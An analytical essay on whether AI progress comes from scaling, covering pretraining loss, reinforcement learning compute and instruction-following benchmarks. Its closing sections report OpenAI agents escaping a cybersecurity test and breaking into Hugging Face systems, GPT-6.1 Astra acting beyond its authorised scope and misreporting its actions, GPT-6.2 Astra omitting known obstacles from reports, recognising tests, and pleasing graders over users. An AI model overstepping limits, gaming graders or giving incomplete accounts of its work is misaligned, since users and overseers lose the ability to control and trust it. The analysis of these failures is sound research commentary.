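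The first and last columns below are based on Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and the middle two are calculated.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
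| About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | More new abilities expected, of unknown kind |

Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted the last column from the first. He adds that OpenAI may not be testing for whatever comes next.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the unusually large GPT-4.5. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3, had dropped a long way by GPT-6.2, and is lower still in the next internal model. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. That was a lot of progress on an almost unchanged base, since GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on Hendrycks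 and colleagues' definition of AGI.

This is hard to reconcile with Pachocki's claim that intelligence comes from pretraining. He could reply that GPT-4's base model already had most of GPT-5's abilities, and that OpenAI took years to learn how to bring them out. If so, perplexity is a poor guide to what a model can do in any given year.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but allows that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small. He also worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser covers the same code with 10% fewer tokens, each token carries about 11% more information, and a model of GPT-4's quality would appear to get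 worse, going from 0.91 to 1.01. The flat stretch could therefore hide real improvement. The fall since GPT-5.3 is harder to explain this way, unless the tokeniser changed again.

The biggest gap in this evidence is that OpenAI published each model's loss but not the compute used to train it. A scaling law relates the two. Outsiders can see that pretraining improved in 2026, but they can't tell whether each unit of compute lowered loss as much as before, or whether the improvement came from more compute or better techniques.

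### Reinforcement learning and Ord's objection

Most of the gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 therefore came from something other than pretraining, most likely reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that improving models this way takes a lot of compute, and that the gains available for little compute have already been made.

Ord began with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They plotted accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition against the compute spent on reinforcement learning and the compute spent on answering. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of compute in both, but only about half as steeply for reinforcement learning. By his reading, raising accuracy from roughly 20% to 80% took 100 times as much compute for answering, or about 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning. He combined this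 with estimates of how answering compute compares with pretraining compute, and concluded that a laboratory would have to multiply its reinforcement learning compute by about a million to match the gain from multiplying pretraining compute by 100.

The early gains from reinforcement learning looked cheap because laboratories started with almost none of it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total bill by only 9%. The next tenfold increase raises the bill by 82%, and the one after that makes it 5.5 times as large. Ord calculates that repeating the growth reinforcement learning had already undergone would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

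Ord also explains why the returns are so poor. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write tens of thousands of tokens and then learn only whether it passed. If it passes with probability $p$, that result carries at most

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit when the model passes half the time and only 0.08 bits when it passes one time in a hundred.

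One reply is that the model may not need many bits. If pretraining has already produced the ability, reinforcement learning only has to select it. Verma's small training runs seemed to fit this account. But the reply implies that reinforcement learning adds few new abilities, which supporters of the engineering view are reluctant to concede.

A better reply uses Ord's own formula, which implies that a stronger base model learns more from each attempt because it passes more often. Raising the pass rate from 1% to 50% multiplies the information per attempt by about 12, with no extra compute. This is a concrete example of Brockman's claim that the gains from successive stages multiply. If OpenAI's curve is right, base models improved a lot in 2026, and a ratio that Ord read off a chart for o1 may not hold for them.

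His figures also come from a single model on a single competition, and the training recipe matters. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to compare recipes. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve with every recipe and eventually levelled off, but some recipes reached their ceiling with much less compute than others, and the ceilings differed. This suggests that a better recipe can improve results, but that adding compute to a fixed recipe will not raise ability indefinitely.

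Ord's argument probably still describes correctly the resources needed to repeat the same training at larger scale, but it has so far been less accurate as a forecast that progress would slow.

### Compute spent on answering

Laboratories can also use more compute each time the model answers. The gains are well documented, at least for tasks where longer reasoning helps. Ord's reading of the o1 chart implies that a hundredfold increase in this compute brings a large gain, and reasoning helped considerably in Xu and colleagues' test of format requirements. But the user pays for this compute again with every answer, whereas a laboratory pays for training once.

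Newer hardware has made this much easier. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated how many requests all the AI chips sold so far could serve at once when models work as agents with long contexts. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), this capacity grew 4.6 times in the year to the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. Peak arithmetic speed grew only 2.6 times. The difference comes largely from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which have more and faster memory. These capacities are calculated, and when Epoch checked them against a real model, Kimi K3, one of the newest chips delivered about half the predicted throughput.

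Epoch expects growth to slow. In its model, moving from the H200 chip to the GB300 increased capacity per chip 8 times, but moving to the next generation increases it only about 2.2 times. Models can still use more compute per answer after that, but buyers will have to pay for more of the increase.

### How fast ability is rising overall

None of these measurements covers all three kinds of spending together. The closest to a total is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and treats a model's result as depending on the difference between them. This lets Epoch compare models that were never run on the same tests, and it keeps the scale usable after older tests become easy.

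Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. The 8-point difference can't simply be credited to reinforcement learning and longer answers, because laboratories put their best people and most of their money into reasoning models, so the models without reasoning aren't a fair control group. Still, the comparison fits OpenAI's flat pretraining curve over much of the same period.

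In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and links this to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The dates match only roughly, since OpenAI released o1-preview five months later.

The growth doesn't seem to have slowed since. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, a score of 161.3. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini*, a page about a much older model, lists 173 as the best score on the index so far. At 14 points a year from o1-mini's score, the index would reach 173 only in spring 2027. This lead over the trend is too uncertain to read much into, because the 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro alone runs from 158 to 170.

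A straight line on this index is also compatible with diminishing returns. If laboratories multiply their spending by a similar factor every year, a constant yearly gain means each extra point costs more than the last. A point also has no fixed meaning outside the index, so a one-point gain might reflect a large change in what people can do with a model or none they would notice.

### Does the progress come from spending or from AI research by AI?

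If spending drives progress, progress should slow when money or chips run short, though it could continue or even speed up if models increasingly do the research that improves models.

For 2026, OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its loss mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, in a footnote to Pachocki's post reported by Free Press Journal. The company also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. OpenAI has some reason to exaggerate its AI's contribution, so its claim that automation played the smaller part is fairly credible, although outsiders can't check it.

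Pachocki expects the balance to change. After OpenAI upgraded a model to a loss of about 0.76, the model began answering old mathematical questions one after another. He thinks that deep learning, like mathematics, contains simple ideas that people have overlooked for years, and that a rapid series of advances in pretraining could start as soon as 2027.

The analogy is weak in one respect, because a computer can check a proof with little compute, but testing an idea about pretraining requires training a model. Small runs can screen ideas, and scaling laws exist partly to predict the results of large runs from small ones. But an idea that works in a small model sometimes fails in a big one, so even AI researchers that never tire would have to wait for compute.

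The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, makes the sceptical case with numbers. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. A very simple model shows what this implies. Suppose that one unit of progress makes AI better at research and so produces $g$ further units, which produce $g^2$ more, and so on. When $g$ is below 1, the total is

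$$1+g+g^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-g}$$

If feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak, $g$ is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI would add 11% to 25% to the progress that people and spending produce. That would be useful but far short of an explosion. Naam's own model is more elaborate, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He also wrote in September 2026, two months before OpenAI published its curve, which Mowshowitz takes as further evidence that progress is accelerating.

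On present evidence, spending still explains most of the progress. AI also contributes a growing share, though nobody outside the laboratories can measure it well. If models do take over the research and one of them discovers a method that closes a persistent gap, that might not settle the debate, because the new-method view would have been right that the gap needed a new method and the engineering view would have been right that scaling was enough to find it.

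### The institutional sceptics

Two surveys of the field by scientific institutions found more doubt about scaling than people at the laboratories express. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research. Its panel polled the research community and received 475 responses, mostly from academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI.

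Critics of the engineering view still cite this figure, but it deserves less weight than they give it. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent researchers in general. "Current approaches" is also vague. Reasoning models were only months old in early 2025, and a respondent might have meant pretraining alone. Most importantly, the poll predates most of the progress described here, including every model from GPT-5 onward, so it doesn't show what researchers think now. The 76% may still be right, since the remaining gaps may need something other than current approaches.

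The other, much newer source is the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford. Every five years it asks a panel of experts to answer the same 12 standing questions and compare their answers with the previous panel's. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 12-person panel that reported on 10 November 2026. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that it also concludes that scaling is running into limits of data and compute. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel sees a shortage of new, high-quality data and considers frontier compute too expensive. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time spent reasoning to matter more in the next phase.

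This is an expert judgment, not an experiment, and the headline claim that scaling is running out is stronger than the finding. The panel expects the frontier to move towards reasoning and compute spent on answering, which is still scaling in the broad sense. It mainly doubts that pretraining can keep growing as before. Twelve days later, OpenAI published a curve indicating that pretraining had just had its best year since GPT-4. The panel had warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

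The shortage of data is still real. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) finds that AI capability is accelerating, but also that synthetic data, meaning text that models generate, still isn't replacing real data in pretraining. Both findings can hold because, in Chinchilla's terms, a laboratory that can't raise $D$ can still lower $A$ and $B$ with better techniques, or spend its compute on the other two stages.

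Compute can still grow, but not without limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute is equivalent to about 20 million H100 chips, and that the leading laboratories don't use most of it. Epoch expects that OpenAI and Anthropic could increase their share quickly for a few years, but argues that continued scaling after that would require an economic transformation. It calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work.

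If a laboratory's compute grew only as fast as the stock's peak arithmetic speed did last year, by 2.6 times, the hundredfold increase needed to halve its reducible loss would take almost five years, by a rough calculation. Better training algorithms, which Genewein says raise efficiency three- to sixfold each year, would shorten this to about two years. Continued returns therefore depend on better techniques at least as much as on more chips.

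Scaling also depends on funding. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, only 27% of it to serve paid use. The rest went to uses such as training, research and free users. AI-related borrowing has passed $500 billion this year, and lenders have begun to charge weaker companies much more. Anthropic has also delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January. The paper links the delay to safety proposals by Anthropic and OpenAI rather than to poor returns. If progress slows in 2027, observers will have to distinguish the effects of voluntary delays like this one from diminishing returns.

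### What continued returns would prove

If the loss kept falling and the Epoch index kept rising by 14 points a year until 2030, that would show that scaling still works, but not that it is sufficient. Both numbers are averages, and an average can improve for years while one component, such as long-term memory, does not.

A halt would be ambiguous too, because it could mean that laboratories had run out of text or money. Known methods might still be enough in principle, but too expensive. The scale-plus-tuning claim would then be wrong as a prediction about the next decade, but not as a claim about what the methods could do with unlimited resources.

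The useful question is how each particular failure changes as models scale. Suppose a failure rate $f$ depends on the loss roughly as

$$f(L)=f_{\min}+k\,(L-E)^{\gamma}$$

where $k$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants and $f_{\min}$ is the rate that would remain once the loss had fallen all the way to $E$. For that failure, the scale-alone claim requires $f_{\min}$ to be close to zero. Nobody can read $f_{\min}$ off the loss curve or off an index. It takes repeated measurements of the same failure in successive models, and even then tuning might lower it.

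The newest models give some reason to measure failures separately. GPT-6.2 Astra comes after the steepest fall in OpenAI's published losses, but Mowshowitz complained that it misreads what users want, and he still does most of his work with Claude Opus 5.5. He is one user, and post-training may be the cause. But if OpenAI's best base model so far can produce an assistant that is worse at understanding what people want, a lower loss doesn't guarantee improvement there.

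## Following instructions

People who complain that a model doesn't follow instructions may mean any of four things, and a model can improve at one while getting worse at another.

The simplest kind of instruction sets a clear constraint. Someone might ask for an answer in exactly eight words, or in JSON, a data format that other programs can read, and the answer either meets the constraint or doesn't. Meeting many constraints at once is harder. A company that puts a model on its website gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions for every conversation, which may specify a tone, a length limit, a closing sentence and a list of words to avoid. Instructions can also be hard to follow when they go against a habit, such as a request to solve a sum and return twice the answer. Finally, the model has to grasp what the person meant. Someone who asks an assistant to make a failing software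 test pass wants a working program, and deleting the test doesn't provide one. People also leave most limits unstated. For example, permission to book a flight doesn't include permission to cancel the hotel.

Similar failures to follow instructions can have different causes. The model may be unable to comply, which is perhaps the case when GPT-5.5 has to write an exact number of words with its reasoning switched off. It may misread the request. Or its training may have rewarded something else, for instance if graders preferred long answers and the user wants a short one.

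There are rough ways to tell these causes apart. If a model follows a rule when the prompt contains no others, it is capable of following that rule. If rewording the request changes the result, the model was probably misreading it. If the model leaves something it plainly knew out of its report, its training is the likely cause. Developers can change a reward, and they can often work around an inability by giving the model a tool. It is much less clear what would make a model understand limits that nobody wrote down.

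### How a program scores compliance

Most tests of stated constraints use a program to check the output. The program counts the words, searches for a forbidden one, or checks that the text is valid JSON. This takes little compute and gives the same verdict every time. It became the standard approach with IFEval, a 2023 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues that has 25 types of checkable instruction and puts only one or two in each prompt. Such prompts are too easy to reveal much about current models. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) reports that three mid-range models followed a single instruction of this kind about 96% of the time.

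The programs make mistakes too. Anand and Chattaraj changed 8% of their programs' verdicts after a pilot check. They then compared 19 of the programs with about 500 human judgments, and 18 matched every time while one matched 80% of the time. The comparison also exposed a bug in which a program had treated the opening mark of a code block as a short title. A more basic weakness is that such a program checks only the literal wording of an instruction, so an answer that crams in a required word where it makes no sense still passes.

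These tests produce two summary numbers that people often confuse. The *follow rate* is the share of individual rules that a model follows, and the *perfect-response rate* is the share of answers that follow every rule. If a model follows 19 out of 20 rules in every answer, its follow rate is 95% and its perfect-response rate is zero.

### The compounding rule

Suppose that a model keeps each of $N$ rules with probability $p$, and that keeping one has no effect on its chance of keeping another. It keeps the first two with probability $p \times p$, the first three with probability $p \times p \times p$, and all of them with probability

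$$P(\text{all}) = p^{N}$$

A model that follows each of 80 rules 99% of the time will follow all of them in about 45% of its answers ($0.99^{80} \approx 0.45$). If it follows each rule 95% of the time, this falls to about 2% ($0.95^{80} \approx 0.02$). To give a perfect answer 90% of the time, it would have to follow each rule 99.87% of the time. Errors compound in the same way over the steps of a long task.

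The rule depends on independence, which can fail in either direction. If the model's mistakes cluster, because it either attends to the whole list or ignores it, perfect answers are more common than $p^N$. If rules get in each other's way, perfect answers are rarer. When all that is known is that the model keeps each rule with probability $p$, the possible range is

$$\max\bigl(0,\;1-N(1-p)\bigr)\;\le\;P(\text{all})\;\le\;p$$

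A model that follows each of 80 rules 99% of the time will follow all of them between 20% and 99% of the time, depending on how much its failures overlap. The probability $p$ of following each rule may also change as the list grows, which matters more in practice.

### Eighty rules at once

IFScale, a 2025 benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, tested how well 20 models could include between 10 and 500 given keywords in a text. As the number of keywords grew, the strongest models' performance held steady up to a point and then fell sharply. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, July 2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, reports a more varied test of five newer models.

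Each model wrote short essays under 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or forbade particular words. Eliav wrote the rules in four formats and put them in either the system prompt or the user's message, which gave 160 essays per model at each number of rules. The last two columns below give the calculated values of $p$ at which the compounding rule would produce the observed results.

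| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | Implied $p$ at 10 rules | Implied $p$ at 40 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 98.4% | 94.8% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 96.8% | 94.4% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 94.8% | 94.3% |

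At 80 rules, Gemini Flash still wrote three perfect essays out of 160 and Qwen 27B wrote one. No model wrote any at 120 or 160 rules. Eliav's description of the result as a collapse to zero by 80 rules is therefore approximately right.

Even with no successes in 160 attempts, these models may still have been following about 76 of the 80 rules on average. By the compounding rule, a model that follows each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 in nearly 2% of attempts, and a true rate that low is compatible with no successes in 160.

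Compounding alone doesn't explain the decline, though. If Claude Sonnet 5 had continued to follow each rule 99.4% of the time, about 60% of its essays at 80 rules would have been perfect, but none were. Its implied $p$ fell as the list grew, even though the added rules were of an easier kind than the five fixed ones. Only Qwen 27B, the weakest model, comes close to simple compounding.

One or two rules may be causing most of the failures. Eliav found that scores at 80 rules stay at the floor even when only the five fixed rules count. Claude Sonnet 5 met all five at least 94% of the time when they came with only five others, so the extra rules must have made the fixed ones harder to keep. The word-count range is the most likely cause, since every required word makes the essay longer and every forbidden one has to be written around. Zhan and colleagues' test showed how often models miss an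 exact count even in a single short answer. Eliav doesn't break the failures down by rule, but he has released the raw outputs, so somebody could check. If length is the cause, the zeros mostly reflect failures on one rule, and they are weaker evidence that models can't handle 80 rules than they appear to be.

Gemini Flash followed far fewer rules when they were written as prose or in a table. With 40 rules, the drop for prose was 18 percentage points. Many of its replies contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's own checking of the rules. Those failures weren't about the rules themselves, and a developer can probably fix a bug like that quickly.

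Rewriting the prompt didn't generally help, and no format was reliably best. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised adherence by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku but lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash. A prompt tuned for one model may therefore need to be reworked for another.

### What would a person manage?

Neither Eliav nor Anand and Chattaraj tested people, so their results can't show whether these scores fall short of human ability. Most people probably couldn't write an essay that followed all 80 rules in one go, but they normally write a draft, check it against the list, use a word counter and make corrections.

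A model can do that too if its harness includes a checking program. Suppose it keeps each of 80 rules with probability 0.95, the program lists the broken ones, and the model repairs each of these with the same probability without breaking any others. A rule then stays broken with probability $0.05^2$, and

$$P(\text{all}) = (1-0.05^2)^{80} \approx 0.82$$

One round of corrections raises the perfect-response rate from 2% to 82%. This result rests on the weak assumption that repairs never break other rules. A model that adds a missing word, for example, may exceed the length limit. Eliav recommends splitting up prompts with more than about 40 rules or adding a checking pass, but leaves it to future work to test whether this restores compliance.

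The engineering view has a plausible remedy, built from familiar techniques, for failures to meet constraints that a program can check. The remedy doesn't apply to an instruction such as "be tactful", because nobody can write a program that checks for tact.

### When instructions conflict

In an August 2026 paper, Anand and Chattaraj investigated why compliance falls as instructions are added. They wrote 22 checkable instructions, such as "use at most 50 words" and "add a section headed Assumptions", and gave random sets of 1 to 20 of them to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini along with requests for advice. With 20 instructions, the share of individual instructions followed fell from about 96% to 60% for Sonnet, 43% for Gemini and 20% for GPT-5-mini. A fixed error rate compounding over more instructions would not lower this share.

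They measured interference between two instructions $A$ and $B$ by comparing how often the model kept both with what independence predicts:

$$I(A,B)=P(A\wedge B)-P(A)\,P(B)$$

Fifteen of the 231 possible pairs of instructions are contradictory, such as at most 50 words and at least 150. Nine of the 15 involve JSON, which doesn't allow headings or bullet points. For Sonnet, about 12% of the other 216 pairs failed together much more often than predicted. The 12% is rough, since the reported 95% interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, doesn't contain it. For example, Sonnet always gave exactly five bullets and always included the Assumptions section when each was the only instruction, but it never did both together. Interference can also help. Sonnet had 42 pairs that succeeded together more often than predicted and 41 that conflicted, including the contradictory ones.

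Part of the decline was unavoidable because Anand and Chattaraj didn't remove sets containing contradictory instructions. Their list of contradictions implies that no answer can satisfy more than 18 of the 22 instructions, and that an answer in JSON can satisfy at most 12. A set of 20 leaves out only two of the 22, so Sonnet's 60% should be compared with a ceiling of roughly 80%. Giving up JSON to save nine other instructions would be sensible, but in one example with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini produced the JSON and broke four others.

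Conflicts between instructions can't be the whole explanation either. GPT-5-mini did worst by a wide margin but had the fewest conflicting pairs, and Anand and Chattaraj concede in an appendix that the number of instructions drives its decline. The model wasn't bad at following instructions in general. Given 20 instructions for writing code, it followed 44% of them, about the same as Sonnet.

They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each set of instructions once, grouping them by type, merging those that overlapped, noting which to prefer in a conflict and ending with a reminder to check every item. Averaged over sets of 8 to 20 instructions, this raised GPT-5-mini's follow rate by 11 points and Gemini's by 3.3. Sonnet's own rate fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance. Neither padding the prompt to the same length nor only reordering the instructions worked as well. A smaller test with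 nine models from three companies showed the same tendency. GPT-5.5 gained 4 points, and the largest Claude and Gemini models did slightly worse.

The likely reason is that stronger models can already handle a messy prompt. This partly supports the engineering view, because better training evidently achieves what used to take a careful prompt. But it also means that this simple kind of tuning can do little more for the best models. The rewrite wasn't enough for the weak ones either. GPT-5-mini still broke about two thirds of 20 instructions with it. Before the experiment, Anand and Chattaraj had predicted that the rewrite would recover at least half of the lost compliance, but it didn't for any of the three models.

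### Instructions in ordinary customer service

Real system prompts contain many instructions that no simple program can check, such as to show empathy or stay within the company's field. Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed studied such instructions at Yellow.ai, which sells customer-service software. Their paper, *The Instruction Gap* (January 2026), tested 13 models on 600 business queries in roles such as IT support agent. Each model received relevant documents and detailed rules on format, tone, scope and procedure, and a language model then counted the violations.

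GPT-5 had the fewest, with 660, or 1.1 per query. Claude Sonnet 4 had 731, GPT-4o 1,121 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 1,330. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the judge, so its own score deserves some suspicion. The researchers don't report how many rules applied to each query, so the counts rank the models but don't give a failure rate.

GPT-5 still had 41% fewer violations than GPT-4o. Most of this improvement came from something other than better knowledge of the answers. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both answered 86% of the queries correctly, yet GPT-4.1-mini broke the rules almost 50% more often. Tripathi and colleagues credit reasoning with much of the progress, but their evidence is weak. Turning reasoning on cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's violations by only 9%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had 1,061 violations, far more than Claude Sonnet 4 had without reasoning.

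All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The counts show that known methods were quickly making models better at following ordinary business rules, but that even the best model then available broke about one rule per answer.

### Obeying against habit

A model trained on millions of questions followed by correct answers has a strong tendency to answer correctly. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) tested whether an instruction can override this tendency. Models were told to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or give twice the answer to a sum.

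Their design separates disobedience from inability very neatly. They count only the questions that the model answers correctly when they ask it to. If $y$ is the correct answer, $\hat y^{s}$ the model's answer under the normal instruction and $\hat y^{ns}$ its answer under the perverse one, the failure rate is

$$\text{IFFR}=P\bigl(\hat y^{ns}=y \;\big|\; \hat y^{s}=y\bigr)$$

This is how often the model gives the correct answer after being told not to, on questions where it knows the correct answer.

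In tests of five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion weights, the failure rate on a set of school science questions fell from 80% for the smallest model to 0.5% for the largest. On a reading test, it fell from 96% to 4%. The models share an architecture and a training recipe, so size probably made most of the difference. For this kind of instruction-following, the engineering view looks right, because the failure nearly disappears with scale, even in models much smaller than the ones people argue about.

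MultiArith, a set of 180 arithmetic problems, is one exception. The failure rate was 5% for the model with 9 billion weights and 18% for the one with 27 billion, although the larger model got 97% of the sums right and the smaller one 78%. The models had to answer without writing out any working, so the larger one may have needed a second step that it had no room to write out. A stronger habit may equally have overridden the instruction. We can't tell from a single small dataset which explanation is right, but Farajidizaji and Raina cite related work by Fu and colleagues, who found that models with better mathematical reasoning don't necessarily follow a user's constraints any better.

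Some of the failures look more like misreading. On sentences from financial news, the model with 9 billion weights failed 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied among three wordings of the same request, with a standard deviation of 47 points. A model that obeys one wording and ignores another can do what the user wants but doesn't reliably understand the request. With 27 billion weights, the average failure rate fell to 2% and most of the variation disappeared.

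### Staying within scope: GPT-6.1 Astra

The instructions in these kinds of tests specify exactly what the model should do. In longer jobs, much depends on what the user would have said if asked, especially about what the model is allowed to do. OpenAI uses the term *scope authorisation* for whether a model stays within its permissions when it meets an obstacle.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete their assignment. OpenAI then built a test based on the incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

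A drop from 48% to zero in one generation suggests that training can fix this sort of failure. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in another test, the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. OpenAI may have corrected the behaviour that caused the Hugging Face incident without correcting the general tendency behind it, although the two tests differ in other ways too.

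The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but decided against it in September. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at the company, told the Wall Street Journal that the model didn't quite meet the bar on scope, authorisation and communicating its actions. In OpenAI's tests, it sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that it performed poorly on tests of how well it follows instructions.

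The model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is finished, and this improvement probably helps explain the rest of its behavior. Jain said it remains difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Most managers want an employee who persists without overstepping, which takes enough understanding of the job to tell which obstacles are there for a reason.

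### GPT-6.2 Astra and the written brief

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and it seems to be very good at meeting written requirements. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the model's slides, spreadsheets and documents follow a user's templates more closely than before. It also cites Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments that require the model to find facts across many documents and meet every requirement of a detailed brief. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass rate was more than twice that of Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models. These figures come from the company selling the model, but the benchmark is a fairer test of useful compliance than an essay with 80 rules about words.

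Users complain about how the model handles unwritten requirements. Mowshowitz reports that most of the feedback he saw was negative, and that the model often takes on more than the user asked for. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user intended. If he is right, the model has learned to satisfy the grader rather than the user, and these complaints don't reflect a general failure to understand instructions. Sam Altman partly conceded the complaint on release day, writing that OpenAI had more work to do to make the models nice to work with and would prioritise this in upcoming releases.

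The most specific evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the release, which has a section on "blocker deception". According to its summary, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller model Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". For example, a model might fail to open one of ten files, analyse the other nine and report that the analysis is complete.

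Omitting the obstacle from the report matters more than missing a word count, because the user has no reason to look for the omission. The model had the information it needed to mention the obstacle, and few people would think a request for a report meant leaving out the problems. The most likely explanation is that training rewarded reports that sounded complete.

OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it is being tested. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, equal scores on the alignment tests could hide worse behaviour in ordinary use.

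The fourfold rise in alignment score that Mowshowitz quotes suggests the opposite. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the model scored 37.6% on a workplace benchmark, compared with 9.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which the model asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. GPT-6.1 Astra had too often failed to ask for permission.

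### A training choice or a regression?

On one reading, these failures come from post-training choices that the next release can correct. OpenAI acts as if it believes this. According to Engadget, it plans to keep GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later versions of GPT-6, find the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. The SemiAnalysis result fits this reading well, since it suggests that OpenAI taught the model to ask for permission within two months of shelving one that often didn't.

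On the other reading, the failures show that greater ability doesn't bring obedience and may even make it harder to get. OpenAI's models overstepped in 2026, then passed a test built around that problem, then overstepped again in the next version, and now leave obstacles out of their reports. Each correction was real, but a related failure appeared elsewhere each time. The new-method view predicts this pattern for patches that don't carry over to new cases.

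A crude sketch of the incentives shows how both readings could be partly right. Let $g$ be the reward that a model gains on average during training by pushing on without permission, $d$ the probability that the grader notices, and $c$ the penalty if it does. Training then favours overstepping whenever

$$g > d\,c$$

Training a model to be less lazy raises $g$, because finishing the task now earns more reward. A more capable model also has a higher $g$, because more of its workarounds succeed, and it may have a lower $d$, because it is better at writing reports that the grader accepts. The same training recipe can therefore produce a less obedient model when the base model is more capable. OpenAI can raise $c$ at will, but a high penalty also punishes harmless initiative that the grader mistakes for overstepping, which makes the model lazy again.

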